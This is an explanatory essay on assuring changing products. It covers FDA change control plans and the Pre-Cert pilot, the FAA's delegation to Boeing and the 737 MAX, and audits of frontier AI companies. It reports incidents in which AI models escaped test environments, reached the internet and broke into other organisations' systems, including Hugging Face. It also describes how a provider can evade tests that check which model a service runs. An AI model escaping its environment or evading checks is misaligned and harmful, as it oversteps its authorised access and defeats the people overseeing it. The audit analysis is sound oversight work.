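A company that significantly changes a medical device must normally ask the FDA to review it again. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to agree to some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan authorised along with the device. The company can then release updates that follow the plan without another submission. In its guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for a plan with three components.

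| Component | What the stroke-software company might write |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | We will retrain the detector so that it also works on scanner models C and D. |
| Modification protocol | We will test each update on at least 400 blockages that our engineers have not seen. We will release it only if the upper bound on the miss rate is below 5% on the old scanners and on the new ones. |
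| Impact assessment | Retraining could make the detector worse on scanners A and B. The separate results for old and new scanners would show this. |

The device must stay within its intended use, so the company could not use this plan to start selling the detector for children. The plan also does not permit the company to release an update that fails its tests.

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider specified at the first conformity assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not require a new assessment.

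This kind of plan settles a question that Ferrario's criterion leaves open, because the company commits to a threshold before it knows the result. But the FDA examines only the original device and the plan. The company tests version 4.3 itself and decides whether that version has passed. The hospital's evidence for the new version therefore depends partly on whether the company follows its protocol honestly and keeps finding fresh scans.

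AI agents can change in more ways than a medical device can. AIUC's list of changes that should prompt a new assessment includes a new model, new instructions to the agent, access to more tools or data, higher spending limits, different users and new kinds of attack. Assessors need to repeat only the affected tests if the company can show that nothing else has changed. AIUC-1 also requires a named person to approve important changes, such as a 10% change in performance on the company's own tests. That threshold would be too loose for the stroke detector, which could fall from 95% to 90% without reaching it.

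### Checking that the deployed model is the tested one

In April 2025 Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had come second on Chatbot Arena. The site had ranked an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and that developers could not download. The public version ranked about 32nd when the site later added it. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but many readers thought the ranking described the model they could use.

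A customer that has a copy of the software can check this with a cryptographic checksum, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the code. The laboratory can print the tested model's checksum in its report, and the hospital can compare it with the checksum of its own copy. A digital signature also shows who issued the file. AIUC-1 lists checksums and signatures among its optional controls, so a certified company need not use them.

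A matching checksum for the model file does not show that the rest of the installation matches what the laboratory tested. The cut-off score might be in a separate file, or the hospital's system might compress images before the detector receives them. The laboratory could therefore also supply 50 reference scans with the scores that version 4.2 gave them. If the installed software gives different scores, something in the installation differs from the test, and the hospital should find out what before it relies on the results.

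Many AI products run on the supplier's computers, so the customer has no file to check. Some processors offer remote attestation, in which the chip produces a signed record of the software it has loaded. A customer can compare the record with the checksum in the test report. This works only if the supplier uses such a processor and the customer trusts its manufacturer.

A customer can check whether a service is running the tested model by comparing the service's answers with that model's. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a statistical test for this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They sent the same prompts many times to a reference copy of a model and to an online service that claimed to offer it, then checked whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same model. Of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed detectably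 from those of Meta's original. A provider may have compressed the model to save money. The differing answers were not necessarily worse, but test results for the original no longer applied directly to those services.

Such comparisons can miss small changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Will Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that methods based only on a model's text output had trouble detecting subtle substitutions, and that a provider could evade them by sending suspected test questions to the genuine model. A hospital that uses an online stroke detector could mix its reference scans in with ordinary ones so the supplier cannot tell them apart. Its contract could also require the supplier to keep version 4.2 available until the hospital has tested the replacement.

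## Approving a developer in place of checking each product

If the stroke-software company releases an update every week, a regulator that takes three months to review a product will always be about a dozen versions behind. One solution is to approve the company and then check each of its products less. EU law already does this for some products through full quality assurance. In the US, the FDA considered dropping parts of its review of medical software made by companies it had approved. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still requires every check on a new airliner, but it authorises the manufacturer's own employees to carry out many of them.

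### The FDA's precertification pilot

The FDA launched its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot in July 2017. It covered software that is itself a medical device, as the stroke detector is. The FDA thought the basic US law on medical devices, which dates from 1976, suited hardware better than software that developers revise continually.

The FDA chose nine companies to take part: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. They ranged from makers of consumer electronics to Tidepool, a small non-profit that develops diabetes software.

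To qualify for precertification, a company would have to show excellence in five areas: patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and proactive culture. Clinical responsibility included evaluating products properly with patients, and proactive culture included looking for problems before users reported them. All five are reasons to trust an actor. Two of the programme's four parts also involved looking at the product.

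| Part | What the FDA would do | For the stroke-software company |
|---|---|---|
| Excellence appraisal | Examine the company's practices and records | Look at how quickly it fixes faults and how often it has to withdraw an update |
| Review determination | Decide whether a product needs a review before sale, based on its risk and the company's standing | Probably require a review for the stroke detector, but perhaps not for an app that reminds patients to take their tablets |
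| Streamlined review | Review the product without repeating what the appraisal covered | Examine the detector's clinical results, but not the company's general procedure for testing code |
| Real-world performance | Monitor the product after release | Collect data on errors, use and patients' health |

The FDA would therefore have done less before a product went on sale and more afterwards.

### Comparing streamlined and ordinary review

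The FDA tested retrospectively whether an appraisal and a streamlined review together supported a decision as well as an ordinary review did. Its staff took submissions the agency had already reviewed, replaced some of the software documentation with information about the company, and compared the outcome with that of the ordinary review.

In prospective tests, companies volunteered products that were going through De Novo classification, a route for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices. The FDA compared its ordinary review of each product with a mock package based on Pre-Cert evidence. Only the ordinary review determined whether the product could go on sale.

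The retrospective tests showed that the way the FDA described a company to its reviewers mattered. *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the agency's final report, identified two workable options. The FDA could give reviewers a brief statement that the company was precertified, which they would accept without looking further, or a detailed account of the appraisal, which they would examine in depth. High-level summaries raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers with no first-hand experience of the appraisals, because they contained more than a simple verdict but too little evidence to assess.

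By the middle of 2019, the FDA was satisfied that companies could demonstrate the qualities on its list and that these gave a comprehensive view of what an organisation could do. It was less sure how much of a product review an appraisal of the company could replace. In its next update, *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020), the FDA reported that the appraisals gave reviewers useful context. But the documents reviewers still needed to reach a comparable decision varied, and the agency was still looking for the reasons. It also found that the documents connecting a product's intended use to its clinical evaluation and performance were essential. For the stroke detector, these would include the results showing that it finds blocked arteries in the kinds of patient it is sold for.

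Monitoring after release was also harder than the FDA had hoped. The companies already collected plenty of data on how people used their products, how well the software ran and how quickly staff dealt with safety risks, but measures of health benefit were harder to find. The stroke detector's logs would record how many scans it flagged and how soon a radiologist opened them, but not whether the patient could walk three months later. Even a hospital that knew the patient's outcome could not easily separate the software's contribution from the surgeon's.

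### Why the pilot ended

The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that the approach was not practical under existing law. In October 2018, US senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith had already written to the FDA to question its authority for the programme and the effect on patient safety.

Several laws limited what the pilot could test. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it collects the same information from ten or more organisations, so the FDA limited the pilot to nine companies. It could not make them provide more than the law already required, and the information they volunteered was hard to compare. When the FDA classifies a new kind of device through the De Novo route, it sets rules that apply to every similar device that follows, so rules written for a precertified company's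 product would also have covered products from companies that the FDA had never appraised. As a result, few devices were available to test.

New legislation could have removed these obstacles, but the FDA also concluded from the pilot that appraising an organisation could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It considered such reviews particularly valuable for high-risk and novel devices. Even for low-risk devices, it needed more work before it could say which could go on sale based on an appraisal alone.

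The FDA deliberately began the appraisals without fixed criteria to avoid constraining the design too early, and the results were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions. It did find performance data more informative than written procedures. Its staff gathered 250 indicators and metrics and sorted them into nine categories, including complaints, defects, security and rollbacks, in which a company withdraws an update and restores the previous version. A company's rollback rate is evidence about the company, but it is based on what happened to its products.

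Like full quality assurance, the pilot was based on the premise that good processes lead to good products. The FDA stated this premise but could not test it with only nine companies. It had also looked for participants with a record of developing good software, so it had no weak companies for comparison.

A proper test would have been much larger. Suppose 10% of products from ordinary companies eventually have a serious fault, compared with 5% of products from companies with high appraisal scores. The FDA would need to follow about 435 products from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

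The FDA suggested that, with a change in the law, it could appraise companies thoroughly and conduct fewer product reviews. The remaining reviews would focus on cybersecurity, clinical performance and anything else that an appraisal cannot reveal. Three months later, Congress instead changed the law to allow predetermined change control plans, which address frequent updates without requiring the FDA to decide that a company is excellent.

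### How the FAA delegates its checks

US aviation law has separate approvals for a design, a manufacturer, an individual aircraft and the people who carry out checks.

| FAA approval | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design of a model, such as the Boeing 737 MAX 8 |
| Production certificate | The manufacturer's system for building aircraft that match the approved design |
| Airworthiness certificate | One aircraft, at the end of production |
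| Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) | A company's authority to carry out certification work for the FAA |

The FAA has relied on delegation for more than 50 years because it does not have enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft. It created the ODA programme in 2005, and Boeing received its first authorisations in 2009. Under an ODA, a group of company employees acts for the FAA. They may approve designs, witness tests or inspect finished aircraft. While they do this work, they are legally distinct from the company and must act independently of it, although the company still pays their salaries.

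This is a narrower substitution than Pre-Cert, because someone still examines the product and approving the company only determines who does it. The FAA was also supposed to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and stay directly involved in anything novel or safety-critical. This safeguard works only if the FAA knows which parts of a design are novel or safety-critical.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

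The FAA approved the first 737 MAX in March 2017 as an amendment to a design dating from 1967. The new model's larger engines affected its handling in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

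In October 2018, a faulty reading from that sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea. The same thing happened to Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after China, the EU and others had already done so.

By 2016, the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification work on the 737 Max to Boeing, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, gives the most detailed account of how this delegation worked.

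In 2013, Boeing employees worried that describing MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work for the company and more training for pilots. They decided to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed. Boeing's description of the software influenced how closely the FAA examined it.

Other representatives knew about specific dangers. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds. The committee found that four of the representatives knew about this test, but found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. A representative also questioned the reliance on a single sensor and raised concerns about repeated activation, but these concerns stayed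 inside Boeing and did not lead to adequate changes.

In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two actions.

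In a survey Boeing conducted in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. But some representatives who kept quiet about safety problems broke no rule, because they were not required to report them. At Poly Implant Prothèse, by contrast, staff hid evidence from outside auditors.

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) reached similar conclusions to the committee's in an audit published in February 2021. This agreement matters because a committee controlled by one party might be expected to find fault with a regulator in the other party's administration. The audit found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS and did not fully know what was in Boeing's safety assessments of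 it until after the first crash. It also found that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not give the representatives enough independence.

The FAA could not repeat all the work of Boeing's ODA unit, which later had more than 1,000 members, so it had to choose carefully what to check. The inspector general found that the FAA had not yet set up a system for focusing its oversight on the greatest risks, and that engineers in its Boeing office had trouble balancing oversight with their own certification work. Dowling (2021) reports in *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process* that the audit also concluded the agency had still not adequately strengthened its processes for reviewing aircraft.

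Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that, even after the crashes, Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's testing of the MAX. The FAA ran these tests in a simulator to see how pilots reacted to an MCAS failure before it allowed the plane to fly again.

### What the FAA took back and what it returned

In 2019, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of poor production quality. FAA inspectors took over the final check of each aircraft. Boeing kept its ODA, which the FAA renewed for three years in May 2025.

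The FAA then returned the final checks to Boeing in stages. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft on alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). The FAA (2026) said in July that eight months of data showed comparable production quality findings from Boeing's weeks and its own. On 20 July it allowed Boeing to resume issuing certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Government inspectors continue to monitor the factories.

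Having Boeing and the FAA inspect aircraft in alternating weeks is a good test of an approved company. If Boeing's inspectors had been more lenient, they would have recorded fewer problems than the FAA's on similar aircraft from the same production line. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA would compare the results, and may have taken more care than they will in later years. The totals could also be similar even if both groups tended to miss the same kind of defect.

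Design approval also mattered more in the crashes than the returned authority, which covers inspecting individual aircraft. An airworthiness inspector checks that an aircraft matches the approved design and is in a condition for safe flight. The problem with MCAS was in the design, so an aircraft that matched it was still dangerous.

The FAA has been more cautious about design. In August 2026, after a review of almost ten years, it approved a smaller model, the 737 MAX 7. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, system safety, human factors, crew alerts and other novel or critical areas.

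A final check by the regulator itself does not always help either. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The aircraft had left the factory missing four bolts a few months earlier, while the FAA was issuing the certificates for every MAX. By the end of production, the cabin's interior covered the place where the bolts should have been. Someone watching the work earlier would have had a better chance of noticing. The FAA makes the same argument for delegation, which frees its inspectors to spend more time on the production line.

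After the accident, the FAA capped production of the MAX. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the agency had raised the limit from 38 aircraft a month to 47 by that summer.

### What delay costs, and what a bad update costs

The best argument for approving developers is that slow reviews also harm people. Suppose the hospitals that use the stroke detector together see 10,000 blocked arteries a year. The current version misses 5% of them, and an update would reduce this to 4%. If the company has to wait 90 days for a review, the old version will miss about 25 blocked arteries that the new one would catch. A security fix could be even more urgent.

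But suppose another update accidentally raises the miss rate from 5% to 10%. That adds about 1.4 missed strokes a day, so after 18 days it has cancelled out the benefit of releasing the good update early. Whether quick release is worthwhile depends on how often the company releases bad updates and how soon someone notices them.

At a single hospital that sees 150 blockages a year, the bad update would raise the expected number of misses from 7.5 a year to 15, and the hospital might need many months to be confident that the increase was not bad luck. If all the hospitals pooled their results, the expected number would rise from about 10 a week to 19, which would probably stand out within two weeks. This assumes that every hospital promptly compares the software's output with the confirmed diagnosis and sends in the result. Approving the developer is therefore easier to defend when the regulator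 requires this kind of product-level monitoring than when the only data are complaints.

Someone also has to act on the data. In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA had already told pilots how to respond to the fault. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and a second MAX crashed three months later.

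### Measuring whether good companies make good products

A regulator that relies on facts about a company should know how well those facts predict what happens to its products. Boeing's safety management system, its procedures for finding and controlling risks, shows what can happen when a regulator doesn't know this. When the FAA asked manufacturers about such systems in 2009, Boeing replied that it expected little benefit to its own safety. In a 2015 settlement, it promised to introduce one, and in 2020 the FAA accepted that the system in Boeing's commercial aircraft business met the relevant standards.

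An expert panel ordered by Congress then spent a year examining Boeing, reading more than 4,000 pages of documents and conducting over 250 interviews. In its February 2024 report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, the panel found that Boeing's written procedures followed the international and FAA frameworks, but many employees did not understand the procedures or know their own part in them. Boeing counted how many people completed safety training but did not measure whether they learned anything.

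Boeing had also reorganised its ODA unit to protect the representatives from pressure. The panel thought this had helped, though managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs. When the panel asked for data showing whether the reforms worked, Boeing did not provide any. The FAA confirmed in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for the Design* (2024) that it agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

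A regulator could use the FDA's nine categories to record each software company's rollback rate and time to fix defects, then check over several years whether companies with good figures had fewer harmful faults. It would have to count the faults independently, because a company that reports few defects may not be looking for them. It would also need to include companies that failed the appraisal. If the link was strong for crashes and security flaws but weak for diagnostic accuracy, the regulator could drop some of its checks on the code and keep its review of clinical performance.

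Such a link would be least reliable for new kinds of product. Boeing had decades of experience with the 737 but could learn little from it about how pilots would react to software they did not know was there. A company with an excellent record in stroke detection might have no idea how its first AI agent for prescribing drugs would fail. The regulator should review products like this itself, and it should also be the one to decide which products count as new.

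### Withdrawing approval

A company has less reason to protect its approval if it does not expect to lose it. The FAA had investigated Boeing repeatedly before the MAX crashes, and its 2015 settlement with Boeing covered two civil cases and 11 other investigations. Some of these involved employees who were supposed to represent the FAA but had represented Boeing instead. Boeing paid $12 million and faced up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. As the House committee points out, Boeing's gross profits were more than $80 billion over roughly the period of the violations. In February 2021, the FAA collected $5.4 million of the deferred penalties, along with $1.21 million to settle two further cases. According to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, both cases included allegations of undue pressure on the representatives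 or interference with their work.

Taking back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates had more effect, because Boeing could not deliver an aircraft until a government inspector was satisfied with it. The FAA could do this only because it still had inspectors who could do the work. A regulator that has stopped reviewing products and lost its reviewers can withdraw a company's approval only by halting sales or by accepting products that nobody outside the company has checked. Halting sales may be unacceptable when hospitals or airlines depend on the product, and the company will know this.

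A regulator can avoid that position by continuing to review a random sample of products from approved companies. This keeps its staff in practice and lets it regularly compare its judgement with the company's. If the FDA had precertified the stroke-software company, it might review one update in ten. If it found serious problems that the company had missed, it could review every second update, as the FAA did with Boeing's aircraft, until its findings and the company's agreed.

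## Auditing whole companies that build frontier AI

The FAA could take work back from Boeing because US law already required someone to approve every airliner. No such law covers general-purpose AI models, which can carry out tasks in almost any field. The companies that develop the most capable models largely decide for themselves whether a new one is safe enough to release. Outsiders have mostly tested one model at a time.

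In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that the company is the most important thing to audit. They call AI "frontier" if it is general-purpose and no more than a year behind the best available. An auditor would check a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The auditor would need access to the company's private information to do this.

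The proposed audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or sabotage, and harms that develop as people use AI, such as emotional dependence. They leave out effects on society as a whole, such as people losing skills because AI does the work. Some of the 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing.

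### Abstraction errors

An auditor can describe one system correctly and still leave readers with a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds of this "abstraction error", in which a correct finding about one part leads to a wrong conclusion about a whole company or system.

The first is portfolio blindness, or judging all of a company's systems by one of them. Besides its public chatbot, a company may have unreleased research models, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than any product. Suppose auditors spend a month on the chatbot and find that it reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks. Their finding doesn't cover a research model that has no safety training and runs on a computer connected to the internet.

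Several incidents in 2026 began in test environments, which an audit of products would not have covered. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

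Configuration drift occurs when a system changes after the audit. Developers surround a model with instructions, filters, tools and rules that send each request to one of several models. Suppose that two weeks after an auditor tests a system, the developer loosens a filter and lets the model run programs. The model is the same, but the test result no longer applies to the system customers are using.

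Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors could examine slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, review each new release or serious incident as it happens, and use software to watch for changes in settings.

Safe parts can also make an unsafe assembly. A model might refuse to run a phishing scam but still produce the parts for one in three separate conversations: a polite notice from a bank, a login page and a program that sends emails. Errors can accumulate too. Suppose a model makes a damaging mistake in one of every 1,000 replies. If an agent built on it takes 200 unchecked steps to finish a task and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. Conversely, good controls can make a model with dangerous abilities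 safe to use.

The last error is to assume that a company with a secure product also protects the underlying model. A developer might require customers to log in, limit their requests and watch for abuse, yet store its model's weights on a poorly protected server. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken intellectual property related to AI research from at least two frontier companies.

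They do not estimate how often audits have misled people in these ways, and few audits of frontier companies had been done. The case for auditing the company depends on how AI developers work and on experience in other industries, including aviation's experience with the 737 MAX.

### Models, hardware and governance

To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to combine three views of the company, which they call lenses.

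The first lens, models and systems, covers everything the developer has built or is building, along with the filters, instructions and security measures around it. An auditor would start by asking for a complete list, and would learn something useful if the developer had trouble producing one.

The second lens is how much computing hardware the company has, who can access it and what it is used for. Training a large model takes a great deal of computing, so records of hardware use can reveal a model that is missing from the list. Suppose a developer has 100,000 AI chips and can account for 92% of their time over 90 days. The other 8% is equivalent to 8,000 chips running for the full 90 days. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, together they could do about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, enough to train a model that EU law would presume to pose a systemic risk. The chips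 may have been idle or broken, but the auditor would need to check.

The third lens, governance, covers who decides to release a model, how the company responds to incidents, and whether staff feel able to object. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Emails seen by the newspaper showed executives pressing for faster testing. An auditor could learn this from emails and interviews, but not by examining the model.

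Knowing how a company is governed also helps an auditor decide how far to believe its documents. A safety report deserves more scrutiny if the person who wrote it would have lost a bonus by delaying the launch.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits differ in how much the auditor sees and how much they take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make these differences clear. In the table, red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

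| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What the audit can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, used from outside, with some filters switched off; written statements from the company | Tests for dangerous capabilities, some red-teaming, interviews with key staff | Glaring errors, but not deception |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests, extensive red-teaming, checking that the audited model is the deployed one | Many errors and careless practices in the areas sampled, but not sophisticated deception |
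| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, processes and decisions, and internal messages about safety | Continuous monitoring, and review of major decisions as the company makes them | Most errors and most concealment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from all infrastructure, and facilities at short notice | Several independent teams, physical tests of hardware, rewards for whistleblowers | Error and deliberate deception, even by a company with great resources |

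The object of the audit changes as the levels rise, which Brundage and colleagues illustrate with a sample conclusion for each level. At AAL-1, the conclusion is about a capability. The auditor reports finding no evidence in three weeks that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor has repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure for one deployment, so the conclusion also covers the company's conduct in that deployment.

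By AAL-3, the auditor can see all major training runs and deployments and can state that the company has no undisclosed run above an agreed size. At AAL-4, the auditor can confirm whether the company has kept to agreed restrictions, even if it tried to evade them. The authors think governments might need this level to check compliance with an agreement between the US and China.

At each level, the reader still has to take some things on trust. An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts what the company says. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. Poly Implant Prothèse, which hid its industrial silicone before each visit, might well have passed an audit at either level. At AAL-3, the reader still has to assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Even an AAL-4 audit could miss a completely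 new method of evasion.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought that with enough investment AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

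The scale combines how confident the auditor is with how much of the company the auditor has examined, which is a drawback for buyers who want high confidence about something narrow. A test on 3,000 suitable cases could provide better evidence about one task than years of AAL-3 monitoring. A high level also does not mean that a company's safeguards are good, since an auditor could be highly confident that they are poor.

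### Can a verdict on a company guide a decision about one use?

Suppose the stroke-software company adds a feature that drafts the radiologist's report, using a language model from a frontier developer. The hospital wants to know how often the drafts leave out a bleed or name the wrong side of the brain. Even if auditors find that the developer has excellent security, makes careful decisions about releases and reports incidents honestly, the drafts could still contain these errors too often.

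An abstraction error is applying a correct finding about a part to the whole, which logicians call the fallacy of composition. The hospital would make the reverse mistake, the fallacy of division, if it applied a correct finding about the developer to this one feature. A company-wide audit protects people from the first mistake but may encourage the second, particularly if the developer advertises the result to customers.

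Brundage and colleagues describe frontier audits as "upstream" work that benefits the many products built on each model, and say that high-risk settings also need assessments of the particular deployment. Their point about unsafe assemblies leads to the same conclusion. When the stroke-software company connects the language model to its detector and to the hospital's records, it creates an assembly that the developer's auditors have never seen.

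It is also unclear how an auditor should reach a single verdict. Suppose the auditors find strong safeguards against misuse, weak protection for the model's weights and a safety team that managers have overruled twice. An overall grade would depend on how much importance someone gave each finding. Brundage and colleagues call for research on an assurance case for a whole organisation, which would combine such findings, but they regard their levels as only an early step towards one. Until a good method exists, a hospital would learn more from the separate findings than from a grade.

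Some decisions are about the company, though. An insurer covering a developer's losses and a government worried about theft of model weights both need to know about all of the developer's systems. The hospital also needs to know some things about the company, such as whether it announces changes to its models and how it protects patients' data.

The answers affect how long the hospital can rely on its own tests. If it checks 300 suitable drafts and finds no serious omissions, that result covers only the configuration it tested. If an auditor has confirmed that the developer keeps that configuration fixed for medical customers, the hospital has reason to keep relying on the result. If the auditor found unannounced changes every week, the hospital should test again or choose another supplier.

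Sharing an audit also saves money. If 500 hospitals use the same model, a $1 million audit of its developer works out to $2,000 per hospital. No hospital could examine the developer for that amount, and the developer would not let in 500 separate teams. Hospitals can also learn from a good audit which of the developer's claims they don't need to test themselves.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

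According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had the same access to frontier models as ordinary users. They focused on what models could do and, increasingly, what models tended to do, and seldom looked at how companies managed risk. During 2026, two developers gave assessors much more access.

Anthropic had already shown some of its internal reasoning to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI. In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of an Anthropic risk report. The section made an argument about the risk of catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automated the company's research. METR published the original review and an updated version, explained the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise the report along similar lines. METR did more than test a model, but it was judging an argument that Anthropic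 had written.

In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information would help malicious people or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see that information and publish their own conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

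Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require redactions in what METR publishes but cannot veto publication. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. They include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes.

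METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later. It assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which is a fact about the company. A laboratory could not determine this by testing Claude, because it also depends on what the staff use Claude for and what else slows their work.

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to state whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't choose between those interpretations themselves,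 so their confidence in the conclusions depends on how much they trust METR.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes its agreements with four assessors, each with its own agreed scope: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally.

The bottom row of this table is the author's own judgement, based on how closely the published terms match Brundage and colleagues' description of each level.

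| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models and safety practices | A separate scope for each assessor |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Embedded, within the agreed scope |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it, and METR can disclose that it happened | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
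| Closest level (author's estimate) | Approaching AAL-2 | AAL-1 or AAL-2 for each scope, and no level for the company as a whole |

METR's position at Anthropic resembles AAL-2 in its depth of access and attention to the company. In a full AAL-2 audit, METR would also repeat a sample of Anthropic's tests and confirm that the models it examined were the ones customers use. AAL-3 is much further away because it would require several years of monitoring, authority to examine anything, and payment from someone other than Anthropic. The May review is closer to AAL-1, the level Brundage and colleagues assigned to METR's earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage.

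OpenAI's four assessments, even if each is good, don't add up to an audit of the company. One assessor might find a model's reasoning honest and another might find the monitoring sound, while nobody examines how the company stores its model weights. Under AAL-2, a lead auditor coordinates the specialists and takes responsibility for the overall conclusion. OpenAI could move towards this by asking one assessor to publish a list of the systems and risks that none of the four has covered.

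METR works with both companies and may be able to compare their practices. Brundage and colleagues see such comparisons as one of the main benefits of auditing, because an auditor can share good ideas and notice when one company is doing worse than the others. They also recognise that developers worry that an auditor might pass their secrets to a competitor.

### What the law requires

Neither company's arrangement is a legal requirement. The main laws on frontier AI place duties on developers, but they differ in what developers must examine and whether anyone else must examine it.

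| Law or code | Developers covered | Duties about the company | Duties about each model | Outside examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish a report before release | Not compulsory, but large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
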